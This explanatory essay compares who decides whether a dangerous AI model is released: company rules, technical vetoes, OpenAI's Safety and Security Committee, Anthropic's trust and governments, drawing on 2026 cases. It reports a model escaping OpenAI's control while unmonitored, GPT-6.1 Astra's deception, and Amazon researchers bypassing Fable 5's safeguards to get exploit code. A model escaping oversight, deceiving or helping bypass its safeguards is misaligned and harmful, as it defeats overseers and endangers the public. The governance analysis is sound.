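A literal halt would have stopped all development of Astra until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, and restarted its largest run four days before it assigned the rating. The framework still contained no Critical standard on the day of the release. Shortly before the launch, Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as the need arose, when the point of the framework was to have standards ready beforehand.

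OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The rule requires it to specify safeguards but not to put them in the framework itself, and it did specify some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved versions, tighter access, monitoring of every use of the model with tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI paused work that lacked these protections until they were in place. It also acted before it strictly had a duty to halt, when it couldn't rule out the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

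The rule probably did make OpenAI slow down and spend money, though nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of the Hugging Face breach, which would have caused some of the delay anyway. It did not bind OpenAI in the way supporters of this view want, which is to take the decision to resume away from the people who are keen to resume. OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming in the same weeks it was trying to meet them, and its leadership then determined, after a recommendation from SAG, that the safeguards were good enough. A Critical standard written in 2025 could have been too strict or too lax for Astra, but OpenAI would have had to meet it or change it in public.

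### NASA's technical authority

A veto held by technical staff avoids the problem of blank conditions, because a person can judge the safeguards that actually exist. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi objected that the 2023 version gave nobody a veto. He wanted all four groups in the procedure, including the technical staff and SAG, to have to sign off on a risky deployment, and each to be able to halt things in an emergency. He thought such a veto would have prevented the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could only advise.

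NASA came close to making technical findings binding on decision-makers after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program controlled its own schedule and budget and also granted exceptions to its own safety requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 components in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and had not reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

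The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical standards for the shuttle and have sole power to grant waivers from them. It would also analyze hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A program manager therefore could not cut its budget or waive a safety requirement to meet a launch date. A program that could not meet a standard would need the authority's consent to fly, although the board didn't use the word "veto".

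NASA adopted a version of the plan by early 2005. Its chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to specialists, each with a written warrant for a particular system or field. The outside panel that checked NASA's return to flight accepted the plan that summer. Michael Griffin, who had become NASA's administrator in April, then reorganized it. He moved the authority to NASA's field centers and split it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Its holders still get their funding from outside the programs they check, and a program needs their agreement to accept a residual safety risk. But if they disagree with the program manager, the dispute can go up the hierarchy as far as the administrator, who decides.

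In June 2006, before the second flight after the accident, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded votes against launching because foam might still break off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They didn't take the matter further, since a crew with a damaged shuttle could have sheltered on the space station, and the flight in July went safely. So NASA's technical officials could stop a program manager, but the head of the agency could still override them. The public did know before the launch who had objected and who had accepted the risk, which may not be the case with SAG's recommendations.

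There is little evidence on whether the authority made the shuttle safer. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority*, simulated the first version and found that it tended either to win respect and keep the risk down, or to lose standing, after which the risk climbed again. That suggests formal powers aren't enough if good engineers don't want the job or managers learn to work around the authority. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but NASA had also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so we can't tell from that record how much the authority contributed.

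### Pressure on the measurement

An executive bound by a rule can still dispute the test results that trigger it. Staff may choose easier tests, draw out less of a model's ability, or interpret "many hardened systems" generously. Critics of binding findings think this is worse than an open override, because it corrupts the information that everyone else depends on. Anthropic, which had operated under such a rule for more than two years, gave the same objection as its second reason for dropping its commitment.

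Astra is some evidence on the other side, because OpenAI rated the model Critical when a company determined to avoid that rating could have argued for High from the test results. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of its test suites. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the protections in the public release, though it broke the public version after another 12 hours.

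By September 1, however, the rating was little obstacle to OpenAI, which had already strengthened the safeguards and released the model two days later. Anthropic worried about findings that might have stopped it for much longer. Pressure on the measurement is probably greater when an unwelcome result would set a developer back more, so a rule is most exposed to that pressure when a long stop would be justified.

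Supporters reply that a company can give the measurement to outsiders who lose nothing from a delay. It can also act as soon as it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did in August, which leaves less to gain from shading a borderline result. Neither step helps when everyone makes the same honest mistake, because a rule that depends on an estimate offers no protection when the estimate is too low. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

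### Holding a veto-holder to account

Technical staff who can veto a release answer to no voters or customers, and they may lean toward refusal for the reasons that supporters of executive control give. If they refuse too often, it's unclear who can correct them.

Part of the reply is that a veto is narrower than the power to decide, because its holder can't release anything. A company can also limit the grounds for using it, require written reasons, and make a refusal lapse after a set time unless the holder renews it. thezvi similarly suggested that staff should be able to disagree with a decision without blocking it, and save the veto for serious cases.

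These limits don't remove the difficulty. Letting NASA's administrator settle disputes made the technical officials answerable to someone, but it also meant that their finding no longer bound the person at the top. Any appeal creates the same problem, because the finding can't bind whoever hears the appeal. The problem is smallest when those people have no stake in the launch, since they have no commercial reason to override the finding.

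Accountability is less of a problem for a rule, since the executives or directors who adopted it can answer for it and repeal it. But they can also repeal it as soon as it blocks a launch they want. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the day it was published. To prevent a hasty repeal, a company could require several months' notice before weakening its rule and keep the old rule for models already in training. The company could still abandon the rule, but too late to affect the launch that prompted the change.

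## The view that an independent board should have the last word

Whoever hears an appeal against a technical finding can reject the finding, so it matters who that is. Supporters of an independent board would give that role to people who gain nothing from a launch. Specialists would still measure the danger and executives would still run the company, but the board could refuse a release and management could not overrule it.

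### Outsiders with inside access

Unlike a threshold fixed in advance, a board can consider both the benefits and the risks to the public of releasing a particular model. In the invented case, it could weigh the hospitals' need for a tool that finds flaws against the 5% chance of catastrophe, and ignore the revenue from the launch. A chief executive can try to ignore the revenue too, but investors and staff will judge the executive by it. The board would have the same political authority that the chief executive has under OpenAI's 2025 procedure, but without the temptation to take revenue into account.

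A decision to release is also easier to trust when the people making it don't profit from it. If a chief executive overrules a warning, saying that hospitals need the model, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was the hospitals' need or the company's revenue.

Supporters prefer such a board to a government because it is already inside the company. Its members can read test results on the day they are ready, question the engineers and follow a model through months of training. Officials have to ask for information, and a company may not be forthcoming. WTKR's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident and the company's safety claims. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered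 subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. That is one side's account, and most companies are guarded with investigators who may sue them, but directors don't need a subpoena to get information from their own company.

A board can also act quickly. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical for hacking. A board that had followed the model all summer could reach a view within two days, while a ministry starting from the published documents would struggle to do so.

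All this assumes that the directors hear what they need to hear and that the company obeys them.

### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a commercial business underneath it. In December 2024 it proposed to let the business run itself, with the nonprofit as a separate charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, reviewed the plan for about a year. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version in return for commitments from OpenAI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, which develops and sells the models. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the commitments would ensure that "safety will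 be prioritized".

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May of that year, the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) introduced a committee without Altman that could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the committee's position in paragraphs 8 to 11.

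Under paragraph 8, the company's directors and the SSC may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. A director who votes to delay the invented model therefore has a good answer to shareholders who complain about the cost. But the mission is so broad that the rule is less restrictive than it sounds. An executive can argue that the mission depends on revenue to pay for safety research, or on OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals.

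Paragraph 9 requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This looks much stronger than the board's reversal right in the Preparedness Framework. The invented model could be on the market for two weeks before the board used its reversal right to withdraw it, whereas an approval right would block its release until the SSC agreed.

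It is unclear whether OpenAI must wait for its Safety and Security Committee to approve a model before releasing it, or may release the model unless the committee objects. The committee's right has to match the practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI said in 2024 that leadership briefed the committee, which could then delay a release. That description fits either reading. The difference matters only if the committee hasn't finished its review by launch day. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain adds that the company hasn't explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

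Under paragraph 10, the chair of the SSC can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's thresholds would permit the release. So the SSC, like an official with a veto, could have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deception.

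These powers are harder to repeal than a company policy. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority and can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

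### Two formal delays and some informal ones

Kolter described the committee's work under oath in May 2026, at the Musk v. Altman trial. He said that besides making the two formal requests for delay, the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review. Some of those requests had also delayed models, and he reported no pushback.

This testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers. The mention of a final review suggests that the committee normally looks at a model before launch, so in practice it may be closer to approving releases than to reversing them. The informal delays suggest that the SSC can also hold up a release by asking questions, unlike SAG, which leadership can bypass.

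This is still thin evidence. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter was also testifying at a trial about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, where evidence that the nonprofit was active helped the company. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

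The hardest cases came after the trial. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI also has not explained what the SSC did about Astra. According to a September TechCrunch report, relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. At the time of the report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his view of the company's approach to safety.

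### GPT-4 in India

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that had strong powers on paper. Each company was supposed to get the board's approval before deploying a model as capable as GPT-4. In late 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested an early version of it on some Bing users in India without getting approval.

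The New York Times reported the episode in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article came out, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors had learned of the lapse by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had brought it up.

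The tests were small, and no serious harm is known to have come of them. The joint board wasn't independent, so the case is weak evidence about whether outsiders would judge a release better. But it does show that a board's right to approve releases can fail without anyone overruling the board. Microsoft went ahead without approval, and evidently nothing in its release process required the board's signature. A company could fix that fairly easily by having the software that opens a model to users block any launch the board hasn't approved. Directors also need their own sources of information, because people who skip an approval are unlikely to report it.

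### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organization and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Few boards have more formal power. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe what happened after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Only one member of management, Mira Murati, had reportedly known in advance. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Within three days, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two and resigned. Murati, whom the board had made interim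 chief executive, also signed. By November 22, Altman was back, and Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board on the new board of three.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make people work for a replacement. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. Many employees also had money at stake because a sale of their shares was pending.

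The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If employees had heard this in November 2023, they might still have signed the letter, but they would have known the directors' complaints.

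The crisis is an imperfect test of the power to stop a release, because the directors weren't trying to stop one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Delaying one model is also a much smaller step than removing a founder, so staff would probably accept it more easily. In that respect, the SSC's power is easier to use than the old board's was. But a halt that cost OpenAI billions and that most employees thought pointless might meet the same resistance, and we can't predict how the committee would fare from two delays of unknown length.

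### Part-time directors

The SSC can formally learn far more than the directors of 2023 could, but its members are part-time directors who need help reviewing the information. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Without staff, the committee depends heavily on briefings from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

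The Foundation could fix much of this itself. Under the memorandum, the company must give it the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But when Not For Private Gain was written, nine of that board's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have been both making and receiving the Foundation's requests. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the SSC in 2024, runs Quora, a major customer.

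The Foundation, too, has a financial stake in sales. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) valued the Foundation's 26% holding in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The directors won't receive this money themselves, but if they hope to spend billions on curing diseases, they have a respectable reason to want a high share price, and may not notice its influence on their decisions.

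OpenAI does not appear to have answered these criticisms point by point. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although it can halt the company's releases.

On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum gave the Foundation until late October to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and this appointment met the deadline about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two such directors out of 11 and calls that the bare minimum.

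Christiano is a stronger appointment than that count suggests. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) until 2021, and later evaluated models for the US government. He still advises the government but stays out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to approve a launch without scrutiny, and with his background he can probably spot a weak safety case without much help.

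But Christiano is one member of a committee that still has no known staff. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and so far outsiders can verify very little about the SSC. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be a natural place to disclose when the committee has used its powers and what resources it has. OpenAI committed to that report in the memorandum too, and it was due around the end of October 2026, but it seems not to have appeared. The four outside organizations that OpenAI brought in to assess its safeguards in November could also help if they reported directly to the committee and not only to management.

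### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders less power over any single release but more over who runs the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed the trust to gain in stages the right to elect a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees, which suggests that few people have both the expertise and the independence for this work.

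Electing directors is a slow way to influence a launch. A trustee who wants to delay the invented model's launch can only hope that the directors the trust chose will object. If those directors form a majority, they can dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI's board had the same power in 2023.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a more direct role in one situation, when a risk report relies on marginal risk. Both the board and the trust must then approve the report. A check is sensible here because a company in a close race can argue that almost any release adds little danger. In the invented case, an executive who cited the competitor a few months behind would need the trust's approval, while one who cited only the hospitals would not.

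Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the trust can also request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. A handful of trustees can't check a complicated safety case themselves, so the power to call in reviewers who can may help them more than another formal vote.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
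|---|---|---|
| Power over a single release | Can halt it on safety grounds, whatever the thresholds allow | Can refuse to approve a risk report that relies on marginal risk |
| Power over the company's directors | None of its own, but the Foundation's board appoints them all | Elects some of them |
| Information | Briefings from leadership, and the chair attends company board meetings | Regular briefings, and external reviews on request |
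| Protection against repeal | An agreement with the state, which a court can enforce | For its rights over risk reports, only Anthropic's own policy |

The trust is weakest on the last point. Anthropic has already rewritten the policy once when its commitments became too demanding. The trust's power to elect directors is more secure because it is part of the company's legal structure, but a large enough majority of shareholders can still change it without the trustees' consent.

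### Who checks the directors

Nobody elected Kolter, Christiano or Anthropic's trustees. A board with the last word can approve a system that is too risky or block one that is safe enough, and the hospitals in the invented case couldn't vote it out for refusing them a useful tool. The board can also keep its reasons private, as the SSC mostly has.

Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A company then couldn't abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. But requiring a committee by law is much easier than ensuring that its members know what the company is doing.

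At OpenAI, the attorneys general provide some accountability. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that they can intervene if the SSC allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, since its members would be breaching their duty to the mission. To prove a breach, the attorneys general would need to know what the committee had considered, so the group wanted them to demand written records of major decisions as they are made. In a letter publicized by the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Attorney General Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's current structure provides independent oversight.

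Bonta's November lawsuit, which relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, names both the company and the Foundation as defendants. The Foundation, which is meant to oversee the company, now has to defend itself in court over the company's conduct.

Courts and attorneys general know how to judge whether directors put money ahead of a charity's mission. They are much less equipped to judge whether directors acting in good faith were right to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe on everyone's behalf, because neither the mission nor the agreements specify how much risk humanity should bear.

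## The view that government should make the final decision

Supporters of government control think that only a public authority has the right to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe on behalf of strangers. An independent director can ignore the revenue from a launch, but has no more right than a chief executive to accept that risk. Companies would still build and test their models, but officials who answer to the public would decide whether a dangerous one goes on sale.

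### Why a careful company isn't enough

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026), who writes for the AI publication Transformer, praises OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but objects, for practical reasons, to the company making that decision itself. Jackson argues that a company loses customers by being cautious, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI stays careful, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta may not, since they are behind and have a lot to gain from launching quickly.

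The argument from consent would hold even if every company were careful. The people a catastrophe would kill didn't choose OpenAI's chief executive or directors and can't remove them. Most countries don't let a firm impose that kind of risk on its neighbors just because the firm has thought hard about it, which is why a chemical plant needs a permit.

A government can also stop every developer in the country at once, which no advisory group, veto-holder or board can do. Doing so would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for giving up its implied promise to pause. In the invented case, the company would lose much less by waiting three months if its rival needed permission on the same terms.

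Both arguments are weaker across national borders. A catastrophe that began with an American model could kill people in Brazil, who have no more say over the US president than over the head of OpenAI. And American officials can't halt a Chinese developer. But a national government's decision still gives some of the people at risk a say, which a company's decision doesn't.

How much say they get depends on how the government decides. The United States intervened twice in June 2026 before it had finished writing a procedure for doing so.

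### An order that disclaimed licensing

The administration had been looking for a response since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that parts of the industry and of the White House objected. In May, President Trump withdrew a draft order hours before its signing ceremony over concerns that it would slow American firms competing with China. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the version he signed on June 2 cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any mandate.

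The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The public release might come much later.

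The order therefore created a technical screen in which the NSA can find that a model is dangerous, but it gave nobody the power to refuse the model's release. The screen measures hacking ability but leaves out biological weapons, and the order doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

The administration may have had little choice about the voluntary part. Another Just Security article argues that it could not lawfully have required permits without invoking an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or getting a new one from Congress. Ten days later the Commerce Department found a statute it could use.

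### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had the heaviest safeguards Anthropic had applied to date. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on June 11, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

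Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the administration then reluctantly turned to export controls (Fortune, 2026). At 5:20 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and the company had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening, and the export control had the effect of a domestic recall.

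The technical assessment behind the order came from a private company. No government test of the bypass from before the order appears to be public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In calls that Friday, the company argued that it was simple and that other available models could do the same things, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later tested its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that's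 right, the marginal risk of leaving Fable online was small. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The bypass also doesn't obviously explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners.

Lawyers differed over the legal basis. Under export rules, releasing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and Commerce can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without first asking for public comment. An analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet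 restricted all foreign nationals and never explained which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, former Commerce adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins doubted that the letter covered chatbots at all, because using a model over the internet isn't an export. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to settle the question.

Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons, or the legal basis. The letter itself became public later.

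### The way back online

Commerce Department staff led the technical talks on restoring Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls in a post on X. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

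In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic said that evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

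If the government's own evaluators rated the old safeguards so highly, the withdrawal was probably a false refusal. A defender of the order can reply that Lutnick didn't have those results on June 12, and that withdrawing a model before testing it makes sense when the possible harm is very large and the withdrawal is easy to undo. That policy is reasonable, but the talks over a single bypass then took 18 days, and the government never published what Anthropic had to show to get its models back. The delay was a real loss for anyone using Fable or Mythos to defend a network.

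Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. It asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

### GPT-5.6 gets a green light

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed the government the models' abilities beforehand and, at the government's request, began instead with a small group of trusted partners whose names it shared with officials. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration had approved the partners, which would give the government more control than receiving a list.

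OpenAI's own tests had put the flagship model, Sol, below the Critical threshold for hacking. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the components of an attack, but hadn't put together a complete attack on its own. The government doesn't appear to have published any assessment that disagreed. It cited no legal basis for its request, though strictly it didn't need one.

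However, OpenAI knew that the administration had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier, after it refused such a request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that action an implicit threat to every later release. It cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which a company wouldn't need under a truly voluntary scheme. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the preview.

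OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from defenders and others. So after June the American government had a power over releases that it had officially disclaimed, and two companies had adjusted their plans to it.

Agencies finalized the voluntary framework in August, but the White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with other governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents,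 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. The law sets out who may raise an alarm and how the Commission can respond.

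A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at the level of the Union, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and appoint outside experts to help. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. Where necessary, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

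The panel has no veto. Its alerts allow the Commission to act but don't oblige it to, and the Commission can open an evaluation without one. This is politically close to the arrangement in which experts advise and an accountable executive decides, except that the executive is a public body and the experts don't work for the developer.

Developers' duties under the Act have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce those duties, including through fines and withdrawals, from August 2, 2026. In December 2026 the power to withdraw a model was therefore four months old, too recent to judge how the Commission will use it.

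In the invented case, the company would release its model and the panel might send an alert within days. The Commission would still need evidence to support a withdrawal, and attackers could use the model while the Commission collected that evidence. But a company ordered by the Commission to withdraw its model would know the grounds for the order and which court to go to, while Anthropic knew neither on June 12.

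### California's published procedures

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the deployment decision with the company. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must follow the framework and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law.

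The company in the invented case could release its model lawfully under SB 53 if it had followed its own published procedure and reported the results honestly. California could punish it for breaking its framework but not for having a lax one. Developers can also accept a $1 million penalty when a three-month delay might cost them billions.

The law makes the company's promises enforceable, and it lets a government that wants to intervene later read in advance how the company claims to make decisions. This is valuable, but it doesn't resolve the argument from consent, because the people at risk still have no part in the decision, even if they know how the company makes it.

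| | Who assesses the danger | Who decides on release | Legal basis | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The NSA, for hacking ability only | The company | A presidential order with voluntary participation | The order, but not the framework |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon first, and CAISI in the following weeks | Commerce, with the White House | Export control law | The letter, after a delay, and Anthropic's account |
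| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, with any government assessment unpublished | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | OpenAI's statement |
| EU AI Act | The company, then the AI Office and the scientific panel | The company, unless the Commission restricts or withdraws the model | Statute | The Commission's powers and the grounds for using them |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | Statute | The company's framework and a report on each new model |

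### What critics of government control fear

Favoritism is the most natural worry after June. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. Four months later it got 90 minutes to withdraw its models, while OpenAI negotiated a preview and was free to launch within two weeks. OpenAI had consulted officials before its launch and done what they asked, which could explain the difference without favoritism. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a fair decision from a vindictive one. The Center also imagines an administration naming its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving the other party out.

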